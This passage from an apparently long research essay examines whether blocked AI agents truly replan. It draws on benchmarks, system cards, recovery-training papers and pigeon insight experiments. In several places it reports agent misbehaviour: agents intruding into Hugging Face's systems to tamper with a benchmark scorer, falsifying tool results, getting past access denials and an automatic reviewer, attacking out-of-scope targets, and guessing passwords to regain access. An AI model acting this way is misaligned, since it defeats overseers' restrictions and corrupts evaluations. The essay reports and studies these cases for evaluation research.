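| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 2.8% | 38.1% |

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current agents. Small differences between the rates mean little, because the judge agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 160 cases sampled from across the benchmark. The rates also apply only to contexts in which an agent had already got stuck, and that agent was often a different model from the one being tested.

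A score of 2 shows that the agent noticed the loop, but its next move could still be a stock one. In a published example, an agent has clicked three times on a link that doesn't exist. One continuation mentions the repeated clicks and tries a new link, which earns 2 points. Another tries the same new link because it has misjudged which page it is on, and earns 1. The action is identical, so the score depends on the agent's written reasoning. An agent could learn to write "I have repeated this" before trying the next stock move on its list.

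A second frozen context would make this a better test of replanning. The page could show that the link doesn't exist in one context and that it is still loading in the other. An agent that uses this evidence should try another link in the first case and wait in the second.

### Inferring aims from transcripts

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were blocked because their tasks were unintentionally impossible as specified. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked,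 rather than to steal the answers.

The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the reason agents gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, which would make an answer key less useful to them.

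The written reasoning matters here because the same intrusion could have served agents that wanted to understand the scorer or agents that wanted the answers. But it is still the agents' own account, and nobody tested it by changing the situation. The investigators couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. With access, a tester could have added a full description of the scorer to saved contexts, which would have given agents less reason to continue if they wanted to understand the scorer, but not if they wanted the answers. The investigation's scope also didn't include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

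The records had other limits. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and it made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. Agents had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

Concluding that an agent has a clear aim doesn't settle whether it is replanning, because an agent can pursue a clear aim with stock moves.

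### Counting the runs that nobody reports

People tend to share logs in which something striking happened. Suppose an agent always goes through the same stock moves, and in 2% of blocked runs one of them happens to fit the obstacle so well that it looks ingenious. In 5,000 blocked runs, that makes 100 impressive workarounds. If people share only those 100 logs, the agent will seem to replan every time.

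The rate of workarounds should therefore be calculated over all blocked runs. The tester should search the logs for blocks, such as error codes and refused permissions, rather than for workarounds, and then code every run found or a random sample of them. Runs in which the agent gave up or reached the step limit also count. A search for errors will miss silent failures, so the rate applies only to explicit ones. If none of 100 randomly chosen runs contains a workaround, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

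The Hugging Face transcripts can't supply such a rate because they don't show how many agents with impossible tasks simply stopped. The experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used a shared message board.

A share of successes can mislead in the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety benchmark in which agents received malicious instructions through different channels. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share of successes doesn't show that this channel was especially dangerous. After adjustment for other differences, the channel had no clear effect. Similarly, if 85% of an agent's reported workarounds follow permission errors, the reason may be that 85% of its blocks were permission errors.

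Even when every run is counted, one log may not show what the agent usually does. Canale and Soulis started with 792 attempts, of which 124 ended in a clean failure. The agent failed at least two of three attempts at the same task in only 78 of those cases, and kept failing on replay in only 62. A stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced only three repeated failures in 210 attempts, and when each was replayed, it succeeded in 60% to 80% of the continuations. A tester who has a log of a clever workaround should also replay the unchanged run several times to see whether the agent finds the workaround again.

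## Reasoning-trained agents compared with chat-trained agents

Reasoning-trained models learn, through reinforcement learning, to deliberate at length before they answer or act, while chat-trained models learn mainly to answer directly. In the most direct experiment on whether the two behave differently when blocked, reasoning models changed their next action more often than chat models from the same family but recovered no more often. Many people expect blocked reasoning-trained agents to replan and blocked chat-trained agents to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with one of its reasoning models, gives the usual reason for this expectation, which is that such models learn through training to "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes".

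### Looping before and after reasoning training

The expectation comes partly from the chat-trained agents of 2023 and 2024, which often got stuck. GPT-4o, a chat model released in May 2024, repeated its action again in about a third of the frozen loops described earlier. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that many later models no longer loop in the old way, but that new forms of looping have appeared in reasoning models.

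Reasoning-trained agents can repeat themselves in a new way, by looping inside their reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if the same long sequence of text appeared at least 20 times. With randomness switched off, every reasoning model looped in some responses, while the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 barely did. Within each family, larger models looped less. A tester who records only tool calls would miss these loops, because they happen before the agent acts.

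Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports very few cases of the model retrying an identical failed action many times, a pattern Anthropic had described in earlier cards. The finding comes from automated summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. It doesn't show that reasoning training reduced these retries, because Anthropic changed much else between models.

Other models still repeat themselves in different words. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes what tools do partway through a task. In one run, Qwen 3.6 27B was searching for files with a tool that began to return empty results. The agent kept calling the tool with new search patterns and gave a reason each time, for example that the file name might end in a number. The first new pattern was sensible, since an empty result can mean a bad pattern, but by the fifth call the agent had good evidence that the tool was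 at fault.

### What a fair comparison needs

A chat model from 2024 and a reasoning model from 2026 differ in size, training data and much else. A fair comparison uses two models from the same family, run with the same scaffold, tasks, faults and step limit.

The scaffold and the limits can produce a difference between agents without any reasoning. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) compared two programs that guess codes at random, one with a memory of failed codes and one without. With eight errors allowed, the program with a memory solved 6.5% of tasks and the other 1.3%. With 56 errors allowed, the figures were 100% and 79%. If a scaffold kept failed attempts in one model's history and deleted them from another's, the tester could mistake the effect of memory for better replanning.

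For reasoning models, results may also depend on whether the scaffold keeps their earlier reasoning in the prompt. In a file-management task, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that keeping it raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 12.7 percentage points but made no clear difference to Qwen3-8B. The tester should also report how much text each model writes, since a reasoning model may use far more computation in the same number of steps.

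### The Loud Failures, Quiet Failures experiment

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The agents worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. They could make up to 15 tool calls, and the reasoning models could think for up to 2,048 tokens.

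Each model attempted every task twice under each of five conditions: four types of fault and a control with no fault. That makes 240 trials per model and 1,440 across all models. Another 480 trials repeated the design for the Claude pair with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, and analysed the other 1,694.

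The experiment had three main measures:

- **Noticing:** a judge model read the tool call, the result and what the agent said next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 86% of 92 trials (κ = 0.69).
- **Replanning:** the agent's next action used a different tool or different arguments.
- **Recovery:** the environment ended in exactly the same state as in a separate fault-free run by the same model on the same task.

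| Condition | What the agent received | Noticed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | An error about an unknown argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | A well-formed but wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | The correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed explicit errors in 91.3% of trials and silent errors in 58.8%, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. If they reported unrelated problems at the same rate in the silent-error trials, the silent errors themselves prompted a report in only (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or 44%, of the trials where the agents would otherwise have reported nothing.

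The 63.3% in the last row is how often two fault-free runs ended in the same state. Recovery after a timeout differed from this control by only about 4 points, though a tester who expected perfect agreement would conclude that the timeout reduced it by 40. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

The next table compares the reasoning and chat versions across all the faults, with the reasoning version first.

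| | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen | Pooled difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 82.0%, 88.2% | 78.6%, 82.5% | 67.5%, 84.0% | −9.3 (−14.3 to −5.3) |
| Changed the next action | 75.2%, 70.8% | 74.6%, 65.9% | 92.6%, 74.8% | +10.4 (+5.6 to +15.7) |
| Recovered | 66.5%, 68.3% | 38.9%, 42.1% | 44.2%, 46.6% | −2.4 (−9.3 to +4.5) |

Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model generate another course of action more than it helps the model check a returned value.

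In the extra trials, prompting the Claude pair to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected didn't help them notice silent faults. The share they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### What the three differences can support

The increase in "replanning" is weak evidence that reasoning models replan better, because the measure counts any change of tool or arguments. Every new search pattern in the *ScrambleToolBench* loop would count as replanning. An agent also scores lower for repeating a call after a timeout, although one repeat is usually the right response.

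Silent corruption, which accounts for 374 of the 1,310 trials with a fault (29%), causes a more serious problem. An agent that misses the wrong value and moves on to the next step of its plan has changed its action, so it counts as replanning. A model could therefore score higher on replanning just because it misses more wrong values. Kraishan released the data, so a tester can check this by recalculating the difference for explicit errors only.

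The difference in noticing faults may partly come from where the models write about them. The judge counts an agent as noticing a fault only if the agent mentions it. A reasoning model may work through an error in its separate reasoning and then issue the next call without comment, and the judge would miss this unless it also read the reasoning.

The lack of a difference in recovery is also hard to interpret because each fault occurred only once and later calls worked normally, so an agent could recover just by retrying. The paper is inconsistent about the missing tool. It describes later calls as normal but also says that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool did come back, the recovery rate may be low because agents believed the message and never tried again.

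For half of the models, the recovery measure also could hardly have shown an advantage in handling faults, because faults barely changed their scores. Two fault-free runs by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 or the thinking version of Qwen3 ended in the same state only 41.7% of the time. With faults, these models recovered in 38.9%, 42.1% and 44.2% of trials, respectively.

Several other features of the design limit the comparison:

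- The prompt told every agent to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. This may have hidden differences in how readily the models persist without being told to.
- DeepSeek-R1 wrote some tool calls as ordinary text, on average in 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran.
- The Claude pair is one model with its thinking mode on or off. It tests the effect of deliberating during the run, whereas the DeepSeek pair also differs in training.
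- Only the Qwen pair showed a reliable difference in replanning by itself.
- All six models predate the frontier models of late 2026, and the thinking budget was small.

Short deliberation did not clearly help these models reach their usual end state after a single fault, although a gain of a few points is within the margin of error.

After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but did so with identical arguments in under 2%. Most apparent loops in these agents are repeated calls to one tool with varying arguments, so a tester needs route classes to distinguish them from a change of method.

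### Newer tests of longer deliberation

Later experiments vary how much one model deliberates. This keeps the model's training fixed, but it means the experiments test the thinking setting rather than reasoning training.

Extra thinking has made little difference on blocked tasks so far. On the 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, Panthi and Abdelfattah found that DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 14 without thinking and 13 with an 8,192-token thinking budget. V4 Pro completed 13 without thinking and 14 with it.

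Larger thinking budgets can matter a great deal on other tasks. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of agents that had to share information to handle a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 episodes under each of three thinking budgets.

| Thinking | Success | Timeouts | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 75 | 97 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 41 | 109 |
| No limit | 59.7% | at least 51 | at most 36 |

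The bounds in the last row come from the 51 teams that never acted, since a team that does nothing can't take a wrong action. With the small budget, more teams acted, but the share of completed attempts that succeeded rose only from 31% to 38%, which could be due to chance. This resembles Kraishan's result, in which models with a small thinking budget changed their actions more without recovering more often. The large improvement came only when the limit was removed, so Kraishan's finding may not hold for reasoning models with larger budgets.

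More reasoning doesn't always help, even for a frontier model. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 navigation tasks, with three runs at medium reasoning effort and three at the highest setting. The model failed the same 14 tasks in all three medium runs. At the highest setting, it solved six of these at least once and never solved the other eight. Even those six may not reflect an improvement, because an agent with a constant 30% chance of success on a task would fail three runs in a row 34% of the time, and would then have a 66% chance of at least one success in the next three.

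Deliberation can also stop an agent from trying. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where an agent with thinking enabled reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. Early users of Claude Opus 5 told Anthropic that the model sometimes kept reconsidering its answer, especially at higher effort settings, and some found that it performed worse at those settings. Anthropic says that not all of this feedback matched its own measurements.

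Longer reasoning also contains more text that sounds like replanning. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025), a study of radiotherapy planning for 41 patients, counted 735 instances of self-correction in a reasoning model's output and none in a chat model's. The count does not show whether the self-corrections changed the model's next action.

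### What system cards report about persistence

System cards provide evidence about newer models, but the results often concern barriers that the agent is supposed to respect. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces just after they had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI wanted the models to stop, but at maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to accomplish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

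Both are reasoning models, so reasoning training can't by itself explain the gap. Astra is the more capable model, and OpenAI trained it to respect restrictions, so its lower figure doesn't mean that it is worse at finding alternatives. A test of replanning should therefore use obstacles that the agent is allowed to get around, and the instructions should make that permission clear. Otherwise, an agent that is respecting a restriction may be mistaken for one that can't replan.

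In a related test, an automatic reviewer rejected the agent's command and told it not to try anything similar. Sol, a recent reasoning model, tried to get past the reviewer in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a variation of the rejected command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in the reviewer's configuration. Astra did neither.

Instructions can strongly affect whether an agent goes outside its task. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behavior elsewhere is uncertain.

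Anthropic describes two incidents, both with intermediate versions of Claude Opus 5, that resemble the two hypotheses. In one, an automatic check wrongly blocked the agent's code change. The agent decided to run the check itself and keep splitting the input to find which part had triggered the block, so that it could work around the check. In the other, the agent was accidentally logged out of a service and guessed common passwords, then found another way in that had been left open. Repeatedly splitting the input is a good sign of replanning, because each result determines which part to test next. Guessing passwords looks more like working through a list. But these are single runs that Anthropic's monitoring picked out as rare misbehaviour, so they don't show which behaviour is more typical of the model.

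### Separating ability from sensitivity to the cause

A reasoning model may recover more often because it carries out remedies better, or because its choice of remedy depends more on the cause of the block. Only the second explanation is evidence of better replanning.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking and chat models on reasoning questions that did not involve tool use. On two benchmarks that combine images and text, the thinking models did better mainly because they made fewer errors, and the two kinds of model recovered from errors about equally often. On a set of visual puzzles, the thinking models recovered two to three times as often as the chat models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the chat models recovered more often.

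When an agent's tools are faulty, a hint about the fault can help distinguish replanning from repeating stock moves. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) told agents what was wrong with their tools after the agents had failed a task. GPT-5.4-Mini then reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% when it received extra computation instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5% with the hint and 53.5% with extra computation. Both models could therefore complete many tasks once they knew the problem.

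*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that help patients with long administrative tasks, found a similar pattern. Lowering the reasoning setting reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's strict success rate from 29.8% to 10.6%. Giving it a verified route raised the rate to 91.5%. The model could follow most routes it was given but often failed to find one itself, and reasoning only partly helped with this.

Neither experiment changes the cause of a block while keeping the symptom the same, so neither measures how much the agent's response depends on the cause. To compare two versions of a model on this, the tester can reuse the export test with two causes, an expired login and a full folder. The tester puts the log entry in the prompt and allows one remedy. In separate runs, the tester tells the agent which remedy to use. The figures below are illustrative.

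| Pair | Version | Carries out the remedy when told | Chooses the matching remedy | Files the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reasoning | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| A | Chat | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| B | Reasoning | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | Chat | 90% | 60% | 54% |

In both pairs, the reasoning version files the report 18 percentage points more often. The whole difference comes from carrying out the remedy in pair A and from choosing one in pair B. A tester who measured only success would draw the same conclusion about both pairs. Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% takes about 82 independent runs of each version.

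## Whether recombining learned moves counts as replanning

An agent that chooses the right remedy for each cause may still be choosing from moves it learned in training. Suppose the finance department's folder no longer accepts large files and the agent's login has expired. The agent compresses the sales report, renews the login and uploads the file. It learned each move in training but never saw them together. People who accept all these facts can still disagree about whether the agent replanned.

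### Three views of the same run

On the strict view, an agent that recombines learned moves differs from one that repeats a failed call only in having a larger repertoire. On the functional view, it replanned if its choice and order of moves depended on the obstacle and the goal. On the graded view, replanning is a matter of degree, and the tester should measure how far the agent's behaviour goes beyond what it learned.

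The best argument for the strict view is that an agent could produce the same run by following three simple rules: compress the file if it is too large, renew the login if it has expired, and upload if neither applies. Such an agent never considers where the sequence leads. Each part of the obstacle triggers its own stock move, and the sequence is new only because the two parts had never occurred together.

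But using familiar moves doesn't rule out planning, since programs called classical planners build every plan from a fixed set of operators. Each operator has conditions that must hold before it can run and effects that hold afterwards. Uploading a report, for example, requires a small file and a valid login, and puts the report in the folder. The planner searches for a sequence in which each operator's conditions hold when its turn comes and the last operator achieves the goal.

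The functional view is strongest where the order of the moves depends on the facts. Suppose a login lasts one minute and compressing the file takes three. The agent has to compress first, because a login renewed at the start would expire before the upload. If logins last an hour but the compression tool requires an active login, the agent has to renew first. The three rules don't settle the order, because the first two both apply at the start.

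The case for the graded view is that every run differs from training in some way, even if only in a file name. A tester can therefore measure how well the agent handles new values, new tools, new pairs of moves, moves in a new order, and longer sequences. This is difficult because the tester has to know what training covered and decide which differences matter.

### Block's lookup table

An argument in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* is a problem for the functional view. Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block argues that all the intelligence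 is the programmers'. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

A similar table could list the right moves for every combination of cause of the block, remaining tools and goal. An agent that used it would pass any behavioural test of replanning because its moves would depend on all three, even though whoever filled in the table did the planning before the run began.

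Block says a machine's intelligence would be its own, rather than its designers', if they gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. For a trained agent, the corresponding question is whether training supplied answers or a method for working them out.

One objection is that the table would be impossibly large. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a tester wants to know how an existing agent produced its moves, so the size of the table matters.

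Ten moves give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordered sequences of three, if moves can repeat. If training covered 50 of them, an agent that succeeds with many of the other 950 can't be reproducing whole sequences from training. A lookup table of stock responses would also need an entry for each situation. With 20 possible causes of the block, ten goals and ten tools that can each be working or broken, there are 20 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 204,800 situations.

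These numbers only partly resolve Block's objection. A modern training set could easily include a thousand sequences, so the tester has to check that training covered few of them. Sequences of six moves make a safer test because there are a million of them.

A more serious problem is that an agent can produce a new sequence without storing or planning it as a whole. If the environment shows after each move whether it helped, an agent that tries the ten moves in random order needs 5.5 attempts per step on average, or 16.5 for three steps. Trying whole sequences at random would take about 500 attempts. An agent with a learned rule for each step might need only three moves. The number of possible sequences is therefore good evidence that the agent isn't using a table of sequences, but weak evidence that it isn't using a short list of single-step rules.

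### Pigeons that combined separate skills

An experiment with pigeons may show single-step rules producing a new sequence. In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee that could not reach a banana suddenly moved a box towards it, climbed up and tore the banana down. He took such solutions as evidence of insight. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, gave pigeons a version of the same problem after controlling what each bird had learned.

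The researchers trained birds to push a box towards a green spot on the chamber wall. Separately, they trained the same birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small model banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere and there was no green spot. Before the test, the birds had never pushed the box towards the banana.

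| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directed pushing, climbing and pecking | 4 | All solved it, three of them within about two minutes |
| The same, but still inclined to jump and fly | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, with aimless pushing | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, without pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
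| Pecking, without climbing | 2 | Failed in 10 minutes, even with the box under the banana |

The slowest of the four fully trained birds took 24 minutes, but it solved the problem within four minutes after the experimenters dimmed the bright filming lights. The other three seemed confused, looking back and forth between the banana and the box. Then each began pushing the box towards the banana, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked.

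The control birds show that the component skills mattered, although each group had only one or two birds, but they don't show how the successful birds put the skills together. Epstein (1984) said in a letter to *Nature*, *Pigeons Canaries and Problem Solving*, that the performances met all the traditional criteria for insight. But he and his colleagues explained them without it. On their account, the sight of the banana and the box triggered competing habits. Attempts to reach the banana died out, which left pushing. When pushing brought the box under the banana, the sight of the two together triggered climbing and pecking. They call this automatic chaining, because each action creates the trigger for the next.

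They acknowledged that their account left unclear why the birds pushed towards the banana rather than somewhere else. Birds that could already push the box to the green spot began moving it towards the banana only after they had also learned to peck the banana, so the banana's learned importance seems to have determined where they pushed.

A later experiment made the chaining easier to see. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) put the box behind a door, which one pigeon had separately learned to open. The bird opened the door, pushed the box out and reached the banana after 237 seconds. Before reaching it, the bird kept pecking the door after it was open, and twice climbed the box and stretched towards the banana when the box was only about halfway there. Epstein attributes the switches between actions partly to resurgence, in which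 actions that worked in the past return when the current one fails. Resurgence closely resembles a stock repertoire, but here it helped produce a new four-part solution.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. They first repeated the basic result with two birds, which solved the problem in 128 and 166 seconds. The faster bird had failed an earlier 20-minute test, pushing the box around constantly. Its training had never taught it to stop pushing when the target was absent. It succeeded after six sessions of revised training. Such a large effect from a small change in training fits the chaining account well.

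Cook and Fowler then trained birds to push two new boxes, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and metal studs that made it almost impossible to stand on. A bird that understood the problem should have moved only the flat box towards the banana. One bird moved both boxes about equally in two tests and didn't reach the banana in either. Another reached it in all three of its tests, but in the second test it pushed the useless box 302 cm and the flat one 183 cm. When this bird had only the flat box, it solved the problem in 24 seconds, and 92% of its pushes brought the box closer to the banana.

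These results are good evidence that producing a quick, direct and entirely new sequence of moves doesn't require understanding how the moves serve the goal. They are weaker evidence that the birds lacked that understanding. Only two birds gave useful results, and they had been trained to stand on other boxes, so they may not have been able to tell by sight which new box would hold them.

The experiments also support the graded view. The two birds in the first experiment had learned to stand on a red box but not to push it. When they met this box in the problem, what they had learned carried over, though less smoothly: both still solved the problem, but they took 470 and 586 seconds.

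### Agents trained to recover from failures

Some language-model agents are trained to recover from errors, which makes it harder to tell whether they replan. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four models on more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80% of which contained planted failures and written recoveries. The PALADIN system also stores more than 55 failures, each with a recovery action. After an error, it finds the most similar stored failure and carries out the matching action.

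This bank is a small, practical version of Block's table. Its entries are sensible. An agent that is refused permission should stop and report, and one that meets an overloaded service should wait and retry. But people and a language model worked out these responses in advance, from sources such as developer forums and documentation.

The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered on the main benchmark.

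| Model | Untrained | PALADIN without the bank | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Gemma's final figure is 89.86% in the paper's abstract but 89.68% in its results table. Removing the bank eliminates between about a third and just over half of each model's gain. The rest came from training, but it could also consist of stock responses. Vuddanti and colleagues say the agents learned combinations such as retrying, then switching tools, then stopping, but an agent that always took those steps in that order would be following a list.

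Testing agents on failures left out of training could show whether they learned more than stored responses. Vuddanti and colleagues built a test set of errors absent from the bank, but the recovery rates they report for it match the main results to one decimal place for all four models. Such a match would be very unlikely if the figures came from a separate test, so they are poor evidence of how the agents handle new errors. The paper also reports that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on unseen tools. That test used the same categories of error, so a stored response to a timeout or a malformed result would still have worked.

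Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, instead had small Qwen3 models practise recovering from their own mistakes. Their starting point is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model makes several attempts at one task. The method scores each attempt by

*Â* = (*R* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *R* is its reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails equally badly, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Fission-GRPO takes a failed attempt, adds an error message and has the model make a fresh group of attempts from that point. Some of these are likely to do better than others, so the scores again carry information.

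For Qwen3-8B, this raised recovery by an average of 5.7 percentage points on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO to 46.75%. When every failure in training produced the same generic error message, accuracy was 44.00%, so over half of the gain seems to have depended on messages that described the particular mistake. The model may have learned to use the information in error messages, or it may have learned a stock response to each kind of message.

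One published example looks like replanning, but it is a single case that the researchers chose, and searching for a missing file is a familiar response. After a "No such file" error, the trained model searched for the file, moved to the folder where it was and finished the task. The version trained with ordinary GRPO guessed a location and then invented a command option. The training reward measured how closely a call matched a reference call, so it didn't specifically reward a search unless the reference included one.

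The gains partly carried over to new tools. Qwen3-8B succeeded more often when trained with Fission-GRPO than with ordinary GRPO in all five settings of two customer-service benchmarks, but another training method beat Fission-GRPO in two of them. These are overall success rates, so better first attempts could explain some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also didn't hold out a class of error from training. On the graded view, both studies offer some evidence that recovery training extends to new tools, but neither tests whether an agent can combine moves in a way that didn't appear in its training.

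### Holding out combinations

A tester can answer that question by adapting the pigeon experiments. The tester trains or demonstrates each move separately, shows the agent some combinations of moves, and saves the other combinations for the test.

1. Choose about ten moves and check that the agent can carry out each one when told to. Invented tools are best, as in the earlier tests with unfamiliar obstacles.
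2. Divide the combinations. Ten moves form 45 pairs. The tester could demonstrate 30 pairs, with each move in six of them, and hold out the other 15. No move is then rarer than the others in the demonstrations.
3. For each held-out pair, write two obstacles that need the moves in opposite orders, like the one-minute login and the compression tool that requires a login. Keep the error message the same, and put the facts that determine the order in a document.
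4. Have the agent commit to a sequence before it runs any of it. Otherwise, it can discover the order by responding to each error as it comes.
5. Repeat the test with agents that never learned one of the moves, like the pigeons that never learned to climb. If they do just as well, either the move wasn't necessary or they had learned it elsewhere.

It also helps to run some held-out pairs in which the agent acts one step at a time and each result indicates the next move. The success rates below are illustrative.

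| Agent | Demonstrated pairs | Held-out pairs, one step at a time | Held-out pairs, order set by the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces whole sequences | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Chains single moves | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Works out the order | 95% | 85% | 80% |

The middle column separates an agent that stores whole sequences from the other two, but only the last column separates an agent that chains moves from one that plans. The chaining agent knows which two moves the obstacle requires but has to guess their order, so it would rarely get 21 or more out of 30 right, as in the earlier check with two possible remedies. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get at least 21 right about 94% of the time.

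A low score in the last column could also mean that the agent misread the document. To check, the tester can ask the agent separately how long a login lasts and which tools need one. If it knows the facts but still chooses the wrong order, it has trouble working out what they imply for the plan.

### What the test would leave open

If an agent succeeds only on demonstrated pairs, all three views lead to much the same conclusion, that the agent is reproducing moves it has learned. If it also succeeds on held-out pairs, but only one step at a time, the disagreement is partly about words. Its moves depend on the obstacle, which may satisfy the functional view, but it never compares one sequence with another. Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into Behavioral Laboratory*, suggests looking for novelty in new combinations of old behaviours. By that standard, the sequence is new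 even if the agent didn't plan it.

Success in the last column would rule out the simple version of the strict view, in which each part of the obstacle triggers its own move. Someone could still say that training had given the agent one more stock move, a general procedure for ordering the others. No result could refute this, because someone could say it after any success. It also leads to the same predictions as saying that the agent plans, since an agent with such a procedure does what a planner does.

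Block's question about the process would also remain, because a table could contain all the right answers for any finite set of obstacles. One response is that an agent replans only if it uses neither a vast table nor an exhaustive search. With ten possible moves, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so a method that copes with longer plans must be more efficient than either. Block considers a similar amendment to the definition of intelligence and replies that accepting it means conceding his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. Someone who accepts his argument would therefore want evidence from the model's internals as well as its behaviour, while someone who holds the functional view would not need the internal evidence.
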